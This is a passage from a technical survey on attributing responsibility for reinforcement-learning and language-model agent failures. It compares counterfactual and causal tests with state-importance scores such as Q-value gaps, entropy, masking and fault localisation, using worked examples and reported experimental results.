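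*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* also assumes that an event stays as recorded if its direct causes are unchanged, and resamples the event if any of them differ. For the courier robot, this means assuming that obstacles arise independently in each corridor. The shares would be wrong in a building where cleaners close both corridors at the same time.

### The fewest changes that would have helped

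An engineer may care less about each decision's share of responsibility than about how few actions the agent would have had to change to get a better outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) looks for the best result an agent could have achieved by changing at most k of its recorded actions.

They use dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by working backwards from its last step. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest expected reward from state s with r steps left and at most c changes still available. If a is the recorded action at that step, h(s, r, c) is the larger of:

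- R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′, r − 1, c), for keeping the recorded action
- the highest value of R(s, b) + Σ P(s′ | s, b) h(s′, r − 1, c − 1) for any other action b

R is the reward at that step, and P is the counterfactual probability of the next state s′. Tsirtsis and colleagues calculate P with the Gumbel-max model. Each changed action reduces c by one, and when c reaches zero the agent has to repeat its recorded actions. For n states, m actions and T steps, the amount of computation grows in proportion to n²mTk, so it increases only linearly with the length of the run.

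The result is a policy instead of a fixed list of corrections, because the best action to change may depend on how the counterfactual run has gone so far.

Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to 73 patients who had up to 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The states were five levels of severity, and the actions were 11 session themes that therapists could choose from. With three changes allowed, the expected improvement was small for most patients and exceeded 3 per cent for about a fifth of them. This suggests that most therapists' choices were close to the best available, at least within the model.

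For one patient the improvement was 9.5 per cent. The suggested changes were concentrated in three sessions, the first of which came as the patient began to get worse after a period of recovery. The method mostly replaced work on changing patterns of thought with behavioural activation, which encourages patients to take up activities again. A clinical psychologist who worked on the original trial considered this sensible, because the work on thoughts is very hard when symptoms are severe. Her opinion supports the suggestion as general practice but cannot confirm that this patient would have improved.

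The method keeps every unchanged action as recorded, so it treats the two assassins alike. In both cases one change is enough, because the assassin who would have tried again left the water alone in the recorded run. Keeping the other actions fixed is a disadvantage with Shah's support agent, because the method would identify the tool call that issued the refund and miss the decision behind it.

Tsirtsis and colleagues' answers also depend on the Gumbel-max model. In October 2026, Lally and colleagues published a version that uses their counterfactual bounds instead, so its answers hold for every compatible model. It finds the smallest number of changes that guarantees an expected reward above a chosen threshold. The calculation again tracks the remaining changes, but at each step it assumes the least favourable probabilities within the bounds. It can also find which actions were responsible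 for a success if the inequalities are reversed.

In one run, an agent crossing a four-by-four grid walked into a fire. With one change allowed, the agent moved back towards the start at its second step. Most of the counterfactual runs then avoided the fire, but none reached the goal. With two changes allowed, the agent instead changed the action that had led into the fire, and more than 60 per cent of the runs reached the goal. The number of changes to allow therefore depends on whether the engineer wants to avoid the disaster or complete the task. In a sepsis run that ended in death, more of the simulated patients recovered as more changes were allowed.

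Learning the probabilities from 100,000 simulated runs, instead of knowing them exactly, only slightly increased the required number of changes. The Gumbel-max model often underestimates this number, so an engineer who relied on it might make too small a correction.

A guarantee over all compatible models is sometimes impossible. In the late delivery without a camera, the lower bound for going right is 0, so no number of changes guarantees any chance of arriving on time.

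### Splitting the effect of one decision

An analyst can also divide a single decision's effect according to how it affected the outcome. In the sepsis case, giving vasopressors at step 10 would have raised the chance of successful treatment from 0 to 0.82, partly through the patient's response to the drug and partly through the later choices of the clinician and the AI.

Triantafyllou and colleagues separate the two parts by adding a third, mixed version of the run.

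| Version | Treatment at step 10 | Later decisions | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Ventilation | As recorded | 0 |
| Mixed | Ventilation | Those that would have followed vasopressors | 0.374 |
| Counterfactual | Vasopressors | Those that would have followed vasopressors | 0.82 |

Going from the recorded run to the mixed one changes only the later decisions, so 0.374 is the part of the effect that comes through them. Going from the mixed run to the counterfactual one changes only how the patient's condition develops, which accounts for the other 0.446. The two parts always add up to the total because the second comparison starts where the first one ends. They might not add up if the analyst measured the patient's part with the later decisions held as recorded.

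The mixed version could never happen in a hospital, because the clinician and the AI would be responding to a patient other than the one they were treating. It still helps separate the two routes, but 0.374 is not the success rate of a real treatment plan.

Triantafyllou and colleagues then use the Shapley value to divide the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI. The AI's later decisions account for about 27 per cent of the total effect and the clinician's for about 19 per cent. This division matters if blame depends on what someone could foresee. A clinician might be expected to predict a drug's effect on the patient and their own later choices, but not the responses of an unfamiliar AI system. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the clinician would then bear 73.5 per cent of the blame for the decision at step 10.

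They tested the division on 8,728 alternative actions, each of which would have greatly improved one of 600 failed treatments. The Shapley shares always added up to the combined effect, whereas the sum of the clinician's and the AI's separately measured effects differed from it by as much as 95 per cent. As the simulated clinician trusted the AI more and overrode it less often, the clinician's share fell, reaching zero when the clinician never overrode the AI.

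A second experiment shows a limitation of the method for systems in which one agent instructs others. A language model instructed two simulated robots that were delivering objects. The researchers made one robot pick up a green object instead of the pink one it had been told to fetch, and the language model responded by sending that robot to a different destination. The method attributed all of the effect that ran through later decisions to the robot and none to the language model. This is because the new instruction could affect the reward only through the robot's movements, which the method credits to the robot. A company that used this method to review a planning agent could conclude that the agent's instructions made no difference.

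All these figures depend on assuming a causal model in which noise affects the outcomes in a fixed order. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice and suggest that future versions could use bounds instead.

### Shares that add up and degrees that need not

Two kinds of failure show how the measures differ. In the first, the run fails only if two errors both occur. In the second, either error alone is enough to make the run fail. Both errors occurred in each run.

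| Measure | Both errors needed | Either error enough |
|---|---|---|
| Chockler-Halpern degree of each error | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley share, compared with correct actions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley share, redrawn with a 0.3 chance of error | 0.455 | 0.245 |
| Fewest changes that prevent the failure | 1 | 2 |

When correct actions replace the errors, the Shapley value gives the same shares in both cases. An engineer who saw only these shares could not tell whether fixing one error was enough. The Chockler-Halpern degree and the number of changes give that information, so they are more useful for deciding on repairs.

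Shares that add up are more useful for dividing a fixed sum, such as compensation. The Chockler-Halpern degrees add up to 2 when both errors were needed, and to 6 for the six supporters in the 6–5 election. Dividing each degree by the total would remove the difference between the two columns. Rescaling Shapley shares can also mislead. For the agent that makes each error nine times in ten, the two shares of 0.095 would become 0.5 each, which hides that the run would probably have failed anyway.

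### Reducing the cost

Computing exact Shapley values for a coding session with 59 actions requires the probability of failure for each of 2⁵⁹ (about 6 × 10¹⁷) sets of actions. Analysts therefore estimate the values from a random sample of orderings of the actions, as Shah does. The search for the fewest changes takes much less computation if the agent has few possible states, but a language-model agent's state includes all the text it has processed so far, so almost every state is new.

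Most of the computation needed to assign degrees of responsibility goes into finding the causes. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) reduces this computation with Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to concentrate on promising moves. The program builds a set of changes one at a time, choosing a time, an agent and an alternative action for each. Once a set prevents the outcome, the program ignores every larger set that contains it, because a cause and its contingency must not include unnecessary decisions. It scores each set by the responsibility the set would assign and by how close the set comes to preventing the outcome, and uses these scores to guide the rest of the search.

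They tested the program on lost or drawn games of Goofspiel and on lost games of two other card games, Euchre and Spades, considering at most four changes at a time. In Euchre with ten cards per player, it found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 simulated steps, while an exhaustive search could take more than 10 billion. In ten-card Spades, it needed at most 350,000 steps, compared with more than 6 billion for an exhaustive search. For an agent that takes 59 actions per session, 420,000 steps would equal about 7,000 complete sessions. The program calculates the original Chockler-Halpern degrees, so an agent that would have repeated its mistake still gets a lower degree of responsibility.

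The program that produced these results was given the noise values in each game. When it was not, Triantafyllou and Radanovic drew ten possible sets of noise values that fitted the record and averaged the resulting degrees of responsibility. In more than 75 per cent of runs, neither agent's degree was off by more than 0.25. Many of the remaining errors arose because the record did not contain enough information about the noise. They occurred even when the search had enough time to find the exact degrees for most of the sampled values.

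## Scoring states by how much the choice matters

Finding the causes of one run's outcome and dividing responsibility among them can take hundreds of thousands of simulated steps. State importance scores usually take less computation, because most of them don't need a counterfactual for that run. They also don't depend on which action the agent took, so an engineer can often compute them once and use them for every run.

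### The gap between the best and worst action

The best-known score is the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values in a state:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Scoring states by how much the choice matters comes from research on teaching. A teacher who can advise a learner only a limited number of times should save the advice for states where a bad choice would do the most harm. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) traces this idea back to 1996.

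For the courier robot, the gap is 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.72 for charging and 0 for both the choice of corridor and waiting at an obstacle. A teacher who can give only one piece of advice should tell the robot to charge.

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) uses the score to choose which moments of an agent's behaviour to show people. It finds the states with the largest gaps and makes a short video clip of each, including the moments just before and after. A variant also makes the clips differ from one another.

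Computing the gap takes only one lookup per action if the agent learned Q-values in training. But the gap depends on the worst available action, which may be absurd. If the robot could also drive down a staircase, the choice of corridor would have a gap of 0.9. Some later versions subtract the average Q-value instead of the lowest, which gives 0.36 for charging, or use the variance of the Q-values, which gives 0.13. All these versions require accurate Q-values even for actions the agent rarely tries. Language-model agents usually have no Q-values, and their possible actions include any text they could write.

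### Confidence and the spread of outcomes

Another score needs only the probability π(a | s) that the agent takes each action a in state s. The entropy of these probabilities, H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), is low if the agent nearly always does the same thing and high if it spreads its choices evenly. Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, turn it into a confidence score between 0 and 1:

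confidence(s) = 1 − H(s) / log(number of actions)

They multiply the Q-value gap by this number, reasoning that a state is less critical if the agent is almost equally likely to take several good actions. Confidence alone can be misleading. A robot that always waits at an obstacle has a confidence of 1 there, even if turning back would make no difference.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, instead measure what happens when the agent chooses again at one state. They define criticality as

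C(s) = standard deviation of R(s, a), with a drawn from the agent's policy,

where R(s, a) is the final reward if the agent takes action a and afterwards always writes the likeliest next token. The redrawn action is then the only source of randomness. This suits language-model agents because it needs neither Q-values nor a list of possible actions. But it is expensive, since every redrawn action requires a run to the end of the task.

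Shen and colleagues therefore looked for a substitute that needed less computation, and found that critical states had clearly higher entropy than the rest (p = 0.002). They treat an agent's uncertainty as a sign that a state matters, whereas Clifford F and colleagues treat its confidence as the sign. The two rules conflict less than they seem to, because they go with different definitions of importance. The Q-value gap covers every available action, while the spread covers only actions the agent might actually take. A robot that always charges has a gap of 0.72 at that decision but a spread of 0, because choosing again always gives the same action. Part of the link between entropy and spread therefore follows from how spread is defined.

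### Replacing the agent's action

Other methods test a state by overriding the agent there. StateMask, published in 2023, trains a second neural network, called a mask, which decides at each step whether to let the agent act or to substitute a random action. According to Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, the mask learns to minimise

|η(π) − η(π̄)|,

where η is expected total reward, π is the agent's policy and π̄ is the same policy with the random actions mixed in. A state's importance is the probability that the mask leaves the agent alone.

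Cheng and colleagues simplify the training by maximising η(π̄), assuming that random actions do no better on average than the agent's own. A mask that never intervened would achieve this, so they add a small bonus for each random action. In the courier robot example, the mask can randomise the corridor and the response to an obstacle without lowering the expected reward. Randomising the decision to charge lowers it from 0.9 to 0.54, so the mask does not randomise that decision unless the bonus is more than 0.36. Cheng and colleagues found that the exact size of the bonus made little difference in their tests, which used bonuses of at most 0.01.

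*Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) adapts fault localisation, a technique from software testing. A fault localiser runs a program through many tests and ranks its lines by how much more often they run in failing tests than in passing ones. The paper's method runs an agent many times and, in randomly chosen states, replaces its action with a default, such as repeating the previous action. A run passes if it meets a target, such as a minimum reward, and fails otherwise.

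For each state, let p be the share of passing runs in which the agent kept its own action there, and let f be the same share for failing runs. The method uses four formulas to compare the counts behind these shares. One of them, Tarantula, becomes p / (p + f) if the aim is to find what leads to success. A value of 0.5 means the agent's action made no difference.

Suppose the robot charges in 100 test runs and follows the default of not charging in another 100. On average, 90 of the first group and 18 of the second arrive on time. The robot charged in 90 of the 108 on-time runs, so p is 0.83, and in 10 of the other 92, so f is 0.11. Charging therefore scores 0.88. The method doesn't need access to the agent's internals, but it takes many runs, and the analyst usually has to group similar states. For Atari games, Pouget and colleagues did this by shrinking each screen to 18 by 14 grey pixels,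 so that similar screens counted as the same state.

Random and default actions may be mistakes that the agent would never make. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, consider only small errors, in robot arms that learn by copying demonstrations. Their score is

C(s) = max F(s, a + δ) − F(s, a),

where a is the demonstrated action, δ is any error within a fixed limit, and F is a learned value that is higher when failure is more likely. To estimate it, they train an adversary that adds small disturbances to the robot's actions and tries to make it fail. In a task that involves picking up a hammer, the score peaks just before the grasp, while the gripper is lining up with the handle. Nothing much seems to be happening then, but a slight misalignment makes the hammer fall. Two scores based on Q-values missed this moment and peaked while the robot was in contact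 with objects.

The next table shows the other scores for a courier robot that always charges, chooses each corridor with equal probability and always waits at an obstacle. The spread is for the day of the late delivery, assuming the right corridor was clear.

| Score | Charging | Corridor | Waiting | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value gap | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | Q-values for all actions |
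| Confidence | 1 | 0 | 1 | Action probabilities |
| Spread after choosing again | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Many reruns from each state |
| Expected loss from a random action | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | A simulator (and training, if a mask learns it) |
| Fault localisation (Tarantula) | 0.88 | 0.5 | Undefined | Many test runs with default actions |

Waiting has no Tarantula score because every run that meets an obstacle fails. Only the spread singles out the corridor, because its calculation holds that day's obstacles fixed, while the other scores average over days. For a reward between 0 and 1, the highest possible spread is 0.5.

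States can also be important for reasons unrelated to the choice of action. Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, look for intermediate goals, which are states that many of the agent's most likely paths pass through. In a grid of four rooms, these are the doorways. The choice of action in a doorway may be easy, but knowing which doorway the agent is heading for helps people follow its plan.

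### Tests with people

Early user studies tested whether seeing important moments helps people judge an agent's skill. In Amir and Amir's HIGHLIGHTS study, people who saw clips of important moments from three Pacman agents with different amounts of training judged the agents' abilities better than people who saw other kinds of summary. More varied clips helped further. Another team used two Pong agents, one trained for much longer than the other, and showed people their critical states, in which one action is much better than the others.

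*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) objects that these studies focused mainly on how proficient an agent seems, and notes that the moments with the largest Q-value gaps tend to show the agent at its best. Someone investigating a failure also needs to see the agent's limitations.

A larger and more recent study gives only modest support to importance-based clips. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) compared them with summaries written by a language model, using agents that had to unlock a door in a small grid world. One agent was efficient, one could see only nearby squares and one acted at random. The clips showed 20 important moments from 300 attempts. Of the 192 participants, 75.5 per cent thought the written summary was better for understanding the agent. But when participants matched a summary to a video of the right agent, those given clips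 and those given written summaries did not differ significantly on any of the three questions, and both groups did better than guessing. People's preference for a summary is therefore weak evidence that it improves their understanding.

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) set a task closer to an engineer's. A simulated car drove normally until it reached a certain position relative to another car, then began trying to collide with other vehicles. Thirteen graduate students had to find the trigger. Eight could search for clips by describing a situation, and five watched up to 40 clips sorted by importance. Five people are too few to measure how much the sorting helps. There is also no particular reason to expect a large Q-value gap at the trigger, since nothing dangerous has happened yet.

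### Tests on the agents

Researchers can also test a ranking without asking anyone's opinion. If the ranking is right, the agent should keep most of its reward when default actions replace its own in low-ranked states. Pouget and colleagues restored an agent's own actions, starting with the highest-ranked states, until it earned 90 per cent of its original reward.

| Environment | States restored, by ranking | States restored, in random order | Steps on which the agent then used its own action |
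|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 31% | 65% | 22% |
| Space Invaders | 30% | 100% | 93% |
| MiniGrid (finding a way through a wall) | 49% | 99% | 76% |

The ranking clearly beats a random order, but the last column makes the result less impressive. In Space Invaders, the agent could use a default in 70 per cent of states, yet it visited those states so rarely that it still made its own choice on 93 per cent of steps. The percentage of states that are unimportant can therefore be much higher than the percentage of steps that are. Pouget and colleagues also took the best result from their four formulas at each point, which makes the method look better than it is. In 6 of the 23 Atari games, the agent never recovered 90 per cent of its reward, because the test runs had missed too many states.

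The opposite test randomises the actions that a method ranks highest and measures how much reward the agent loses. Cheng and colleagues use a fidelity score for this:

fidelity = log(d / d_max) − log(l / L)

Here d is the average change in reward, d_max is the largest possible change, l is the number of steps randomised and L is the length of the run. If randomising a tenth of the steps changes the reward by half the maximum, the score is log 5, or about 1.6. A score of 0 means that the reward changes only in proportion to the number of steps randomised. They tested the top 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of steps on 500 runs, and repeated each test three times. Their mask had about the same fidelity as the original StateMask and took 16.8 per cent less time to train. Since both masks learn which states can tolerate random actions, the test shows that they learned this well, but not that random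 actions are the right standard of importance.

A more independent test is whether the ranking helps improve the agent. Cheng and colleagues resumed training from a mixture of the usual starting points and the states their mask ranked highest. In a driving simulator, this raised the average reward from 10.3 to 17.0, compared with 11.7 when they picked states at random. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the ranking made little difference: the average reward was 3,664 with the top-ranked states and 3,649 with random ones.

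Ciftci and colleagues used several scores to decide which moments of a demonstration a robot arm should copy most carefully. They tested each score on four simulated tasks, with 100 trials per task.

| Score used to weight the demonstrations | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None (all moments equal) | 48.5% |
| Closeness to the object | 2.0% |
| Small movements | 34.0% |
| Variance of Q-values | 49.2% |
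| Best minus average Q-value | 46.0% |
| Worst effect of a small error | 61.5% |

Weighting by Q-values was about as good as not weighting. The small-error score did much better on average, although it gave no improvement on inserting a peg. Ciftci and colleagues explain that the score helps only if the robot was making its larger errors at critical moments, which it was not doing on that task. On a real robot arm, weighting by the score raised the success rate from 56 to 76 per cent for stacking cubes and from 56 to 88 per cent for hanging up a roll of tape. Each rate comes from 25 trials, so the improvement for cubes is five more successes. Learning the score took 50 runs with the adversary for the cubes and 150 for the tape, which would be a problem if failures caused damage.

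These results favour the small-error score for imitation learning, where errors are usually small. They don't imply it is best for a support agent deciding whether to pay a refund, because that agent's mistakes are not small deviations from a correct action.

The evidence for the confidence score is weaker. Clifford F and colleagues ranked whole runs of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, by their average importance and examined the top five. With the Q-value gap alone, these runs earned an average reward of 117 and lasted until the 1,000-step limit. Multiplying the gap by confidence raised the average only to 121. Multiplying it by a measure of closeness to the goal, based on the reward expected from each state, raised the average to 207. But a score that includes expected reward will naturally favor runs with high rewards. The test therefore shows that the score can find good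 runs and gives little information about which decisions made them good.

### How few states matter

Shen and colleagues measured how criticality is distributed in a language-model agent that answers questions by searching and reading web pages. Their results, first released in December 2025, cover 294 states from 70 questions. In more than half of the states, choosing the action again had almost no effect on the final reward. In about a tenth, or fewer than one state for every two questions, the standard deviation of the reward was above 0.4. If the reward is either 0 or 1, that means between 20 and 80 per cent of the redrawn actions led to success.

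The most critical states tended to come early and to involve choosing search terms or a page to open. Summarising a page and writing the answer mattered less. This makes sense, since a poor search can leave the agent without the information it needs. However, neither a step's position nor its type was enough to predict how critical it was.

Training results support the view that most steps can be ignored, at least for learning. Shen and colleagues trained one model on an average of 32 actions per question, all from high-entropy states, and another on all of its actions, about 115 per question. The first model did modestly better on a measure of answer accuracy, scoring 59.2 against 57.4, with 72 per cent fewer actions. In a separate comparison with shorter runs, choosing states by entropy also gave a modest gain over choosing them at random, 58.4 against 56.2.

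A near-zero spread can mean either that nothing depends on the choice or that the agent would make the same choice every time. If an agent always trusts the first search result, and that result is wrong, choosing again will repeat the error and make a harmful step seem unimportant. The finding that half of the states barely matter therefore applies to the actions this agent would consider. An agent with other habits might have different critical states, and tasks with hundreds of steps might have a different proportion of them.

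### Choice and luck

A state's importance score doesn't depend on whether the agent chose well or badly there. In CartPole, Pouget and colleagues compared a strong policy with a weak one and found that the two policies agreed on 80 per cent of actions in the top tenth of states. The weak policy's shortcomings were mostly in lower-ranked states, so an engineer who inspected only the top-ranked states might find little to fix.

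To score the action that the agent took, an analyst can use its advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the expected reward from state s if the agent follows its policy, so the advantage measures how much better the action was than the agent's average choice. For a robot that always charges, all three recorded actions have an advantage of 0.

Advantages also allow an analyst to split a result into choice and luck. At each step, the agent's choice changes the expected reward from V(s) to Q(s, a). The environment's response then changes it from Q(s, a) to r + V(s′), where r is the reward at that step and s′ is the next state. When the changes are added up over the whole run, the intermediate values cancel:

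total reward − V(first state) = Σ [Q(s, a) − V(s)] + Σ [r + V(s′) − Q(s, a)]

The first sum is choice and the second is luck. For the late delivery they are:

| Decision | Expected reward before | After the choice | After the environment's response | Choice | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Go left | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot could expect to earn 0.9 but earned 0, and the whole loss is due to luck. This is true even if the right corridor was clear, in which case going left was a but-for cause of the delay.

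Suppose a robot normally charges but skips charging once and is late. Its choice accounts for 0.72 of the loss and luck for 0.18. But if the robot always skips charging, its expected reward is only 0.18 from the start. Skipping then has an advantage of 0, and the method attributes the whole loss of 0.18 to luck. The method therefore attributes none of the loss to an agent's bad habits, just as an agent's repeated mistakes lower its degree of responsibility on the Chockler-Halpern measure. Comparing each action with the best one available, instead of the agent's average, avoids this.

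Language-model agents rarely come with values for Q or V, so analysts estimate them from repeated runs. Shen and colleagues start several runs from the same state and arrange them in a tree. They calculate an action's advantage as the expected reward from the state it led to minus the expected reward from the state before it. Training with each action's own advantage, instead of the run's final reward, raised answer accuracy from 52.9 to 58.4. But their formula counts the environment's response as part of the action's effect. For the courier robot, it would give going left an advantage of −0.9, which attributes the effect of the obstacle to the choice. This matters less for their search agent, which trained on a fixed copy of Wikipedia, but it could matter a lot for an agent that deals with customers.

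The split also depends on what the state includes. Suppose a camera shows the robot both corridors before it chooses, and on this day only the left one has an obstacle. If the robot ignores the camera and still chooses each corridor with equal probability, its expected reward at that point is 0.5. The fall from 0.9 to 0.5 is bad luck, because a corridor happened to have an obstacle, and the fall from 0.5 to 0 is now due to choosing the left corridor. The robot behaved exactly as before, but more than half of the loss has moved from luck to choice because the robot now had the information to avoid the delay.

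## Where importance scores and causal tests disagree

An importance score and a causal test can give opposite answers about the same run. The table shows this for the late delivery, listing each decision's Q-value gap and but-for verdict, first for a building where obstacles arise separately in each corridor, then for one where cleaners close both corridors at once.

| Decision | Q-value gap | But-for cause, separate obstacles | But-for cause, shared closure | Auditor's conclusion from the score | Auditor's conclusion from the test |
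|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0.72 | No | No | Examine this first | Charging did not cause the delay |
| Go left | 0 | Yes, with probability 0.9 | No | Ignore it | Find out whether the right corridor was clear |
| Wait | 0 | No | No | Ignore it | Waiting did not cause the delay |

An auditor who relied on the importance score would examine the charging decision and find nothing wrong with it. With the causal test, the auditor would look at the corridor instead, but would first have to find out how obstacles arise in this building. If the cleaners closed both corridors, none of the robot's decisions caused the delay, and the auditor should talk to the cleaners. The Q-values are the same in both buildings, so the auditor can't use a score computed from them to tell the buildings apart.

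### Patterns of disagreement

The high score for charging reflects a mistake that the robot could have made but didn't. This pattern is probably common in competent agents. Pouget and colleagues suggest that training corrects an agent's behaviour in the most important states first, which would explain why their strong and weak CartPole policies mostly agreed in those states.

The corridor is the reverse case. The state has no importance, but the robot's choice there may still have decided the outcome. Even if it did, the auditor should not retrain the robot to go right, because the right corridor is no better on average. Installing a camera in each corridor would help more than changing the policy.

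In other cases the score is a poor guide even to what matters in general. If the robot could also drive down a staircase, the choice of corridor would rank above charging. Subtracting the average Q-value instead of the lowest would reduce the corridor's score from 0.9 to 0.3. The entropy of the robot's choice would not change, because the robot never takes the stairs. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) also uses an entropy score, but because its method produces no Q-values. In a small Pacman game where eating a pill loses points, Luss and colleagues similarly found a large gap when one available move would have eaten the pill, which an agent trained for that game has good reason to avoid.

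Changing the action at a moment with a large Q-value gap can also have little effect on what happens next. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, made a simulated car take a different action at one moment, then let it drive normally for seven steps. When they chose the moments by Q-value gap, the car usually returned to its original path, and the two runs looked almost identical. Q-values account for this recovery, so the large gaps probably came from a brief loss of reward or from errors in the learned values. If the outcome were a crash, changing such an action would rarely have prevented it. Amitai and colleagues note that this depends on the task, because in some tasks an agent cannot return to its original course.

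Some decisions matter only together. On the day when a weak battery and an obstacle would each have delayed the robot, the cause was the pair of decisions to skip charging and go left. The importance score picks out only the decision to skip charging, so an auditor might recommend charging, but that alone would not have got the parcel there on time. A causal test that changes one decision at a time also misses the cause, because the parcel is late whichever decision is changed. The auditor has to test changing both decisions together.

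Experiments on Atari games show the same thing on a larger scale. In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) replaced an agent's actions with random ones for 1 to 32 consecutive steps and measured how much reward it lost. In the shooting game Beamrider, one random action had little effect on one of their agents unless the importance score was above 5, but sixteen in a row had a noticeable effect even when the score was 1. A low score therefore means that a single mistake is probably harmless, but it is a much less reliable guide to the effect of several in a row.

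The last pattern arises when an agent's own values are wrong. Suppose the courier robot has wrongly learned that its battery always lasts. It then assigns a Q-value of 0.9 to both charging and skipping, and may well skip. The true gap is 0.72, but the gap computed from the robot's values is 0, so the same error can cause the bad decision and keep the auditor from finding it. This can happen even when an agent performs well overall. One of Grushin and colleagues' agents averaged between 20 and 21 points at Pong, where the maximum is 21, yet its network's importance estimates seemed too low for a whole range of situations.

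A bad policy can also distort the measured loss from random actions. If an agent is already steering towards its own destruction, acting randomly would make little difference, so the measured loss is small even when a good action might have saved it. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that the quick score is usually still high in such cases, because the agent learned its values from many similar situations in which it behaved better. The but-for test avoids the problem by checking whether any alternative would have changed the outcome, instead of comparing the agent with random behaviour.

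### Experiments that compare the two

Few experiments compare the two families directly. The earliest clear example is McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, which sets a causal ranking of an agent's decisions against the fault-localisation ranking of Pouget and colleagues. The causal score of a decision is the expected reward with the agent's own action, minus the average expected reward with a random action at that step:

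C(s, a) = V(with a) − average of V(with a random action)

McNamee and Chockler tested both rankings in 20 grid environments where an agent has to reach a goal without falling into lava. Like Pouget and colleagues, they judged each ranking by how much reward the agent kept when it chose its own actions only in the highest-ranked states and acted randomly elsewhere. The two rankings performed about equally well overall, though McNamee and Chockler argue that the causal method is more direct and easier to interpret.

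One likely reason for the tie is that the fault-localisation method is already close to a causal experiment. It overrides the agent in randomly chosen states, so a difference between passing and failing runs mostly reflects the effect of the override. Both methods also average over many runs, so the experiment compares two ways of estimating general importance and does not show how well either would identify the cause of one failure. McNamee and Chockler leave combinations of decisions to future work.

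Grushin and colleagues made the most informative later comparison of a quick score with the measured loss from random actions. They trained two agents on Pong and two on Beamrider. The quick score was the Q-value gap for one type of agent and the gap between the highest and lowest log-probabilities of its actions for the other. They collected 1,000 pairs of quick scores and measured losses for each agent and found a "noisy, weak relationship". Some high scores came with almost no loss, and some low scores came with a large loss.

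Grushin and colleagues also looked at the step just before each Beamrider agent was destroyed. The quick score at that step was in the top 5 per cent of all scores in 22 per cent of cases for one agent and 47 per cent for the other, roughly four and nine times the rate expected from choosing steps at random. They suggest that a person who supervised 5 per cent of decisions could prevent about half of the second agent's losses. But they did not test whether a different action at that step would have saved the agent, so the decisive mistake may have come earlier, when the score was low.

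*Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares causal and non-causal scores for features of the state, such as a vehicle's speed, rather than for an agent's decisions. The two scores agree when the policy is deterministic, there is no noise, and the feature does not influence other features. Noise is also why the importance score and the causal test disagree about the choice of corridor.

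In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) compared how often models agree about where a language-model agent's run went wrong with how well they can repair it. They gave 13 models the logs of 62 failed runs of simulated back-office work, and for each run the model named one step and a replacement action. They then restarted the agent from that step with the new action. The models that most often named the step favoured by the others did not reliably give the most helpful corrections (rank correlation 0.43). This correlation is rough because the models differed too little in repair to be ranked reliably, but it suggests that agreement about the failing step is an imperfect substitute for a causal test.

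### What scores do better

A score based on Q-values or transition probabilities doesn't require a model of the noise. The auditor of the late delivery can compute the gap for the decision to charge without knowing whether the corridors close at the same time. Fault localisation doesn't need Q-values, and it works on Atari games, where listing every possible cause would be impractical.

Importance scores can also identify dangers that have not yet caused harm. A causal test starts from an outcome, so it can't find a risk in a run that went well. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) uses importance to search for such risks. The method takes a model of the environment and calculates, for each state, the highest and lowest probability of staying safe under any policy. It ranks states by how much the choice of action changes the highest probability, looks up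 what the agent does in the top-ranked states, fixes those actions in the model, and calculates again. It stops when the two probabilities are close enough in every state. The ranking does not use the agent's own Q-values, so the agent's misjudgments can't lower a dangerous state's rank.

One test of this method used a grid with 196 states, where slippery tiles surround a pool of lava. The agent always started from the same place in training. The method classified all 196 states after checking the agent's choice in only 33, and found 51 where the agent was not guaranteed to avoid the lava. Without the ranking, it had to check almost every state. A second agent, trained from random starting points, was safe in every state where safety was possible. An auditor who read only logs of runs from the usual start might never have noticed the difference between the two agents.

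In a larger test with 25,517 possible states, a simulated drone had to fly between buildings in wind. Its designers had aimed for safety, but in the strongest wind the method found 775 states where the drone behaved unsafely even though it could have flown safely. The method's guarantees hold only if the model of the environment is accurate. For very large problems, Pranger and colleagues group similar states and test a fifth of each group, so they can miss unsafe behaviour in the rest.

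### What causal tests do better

A causal test shows which decisions caused the outcome of a particular run. It can show that a decision that looks important didn't cause the outcome, that one that looked harmless did, or that nothing the agent could have done would have helped. A score that averages over runs can't show this, even if it is accurate.

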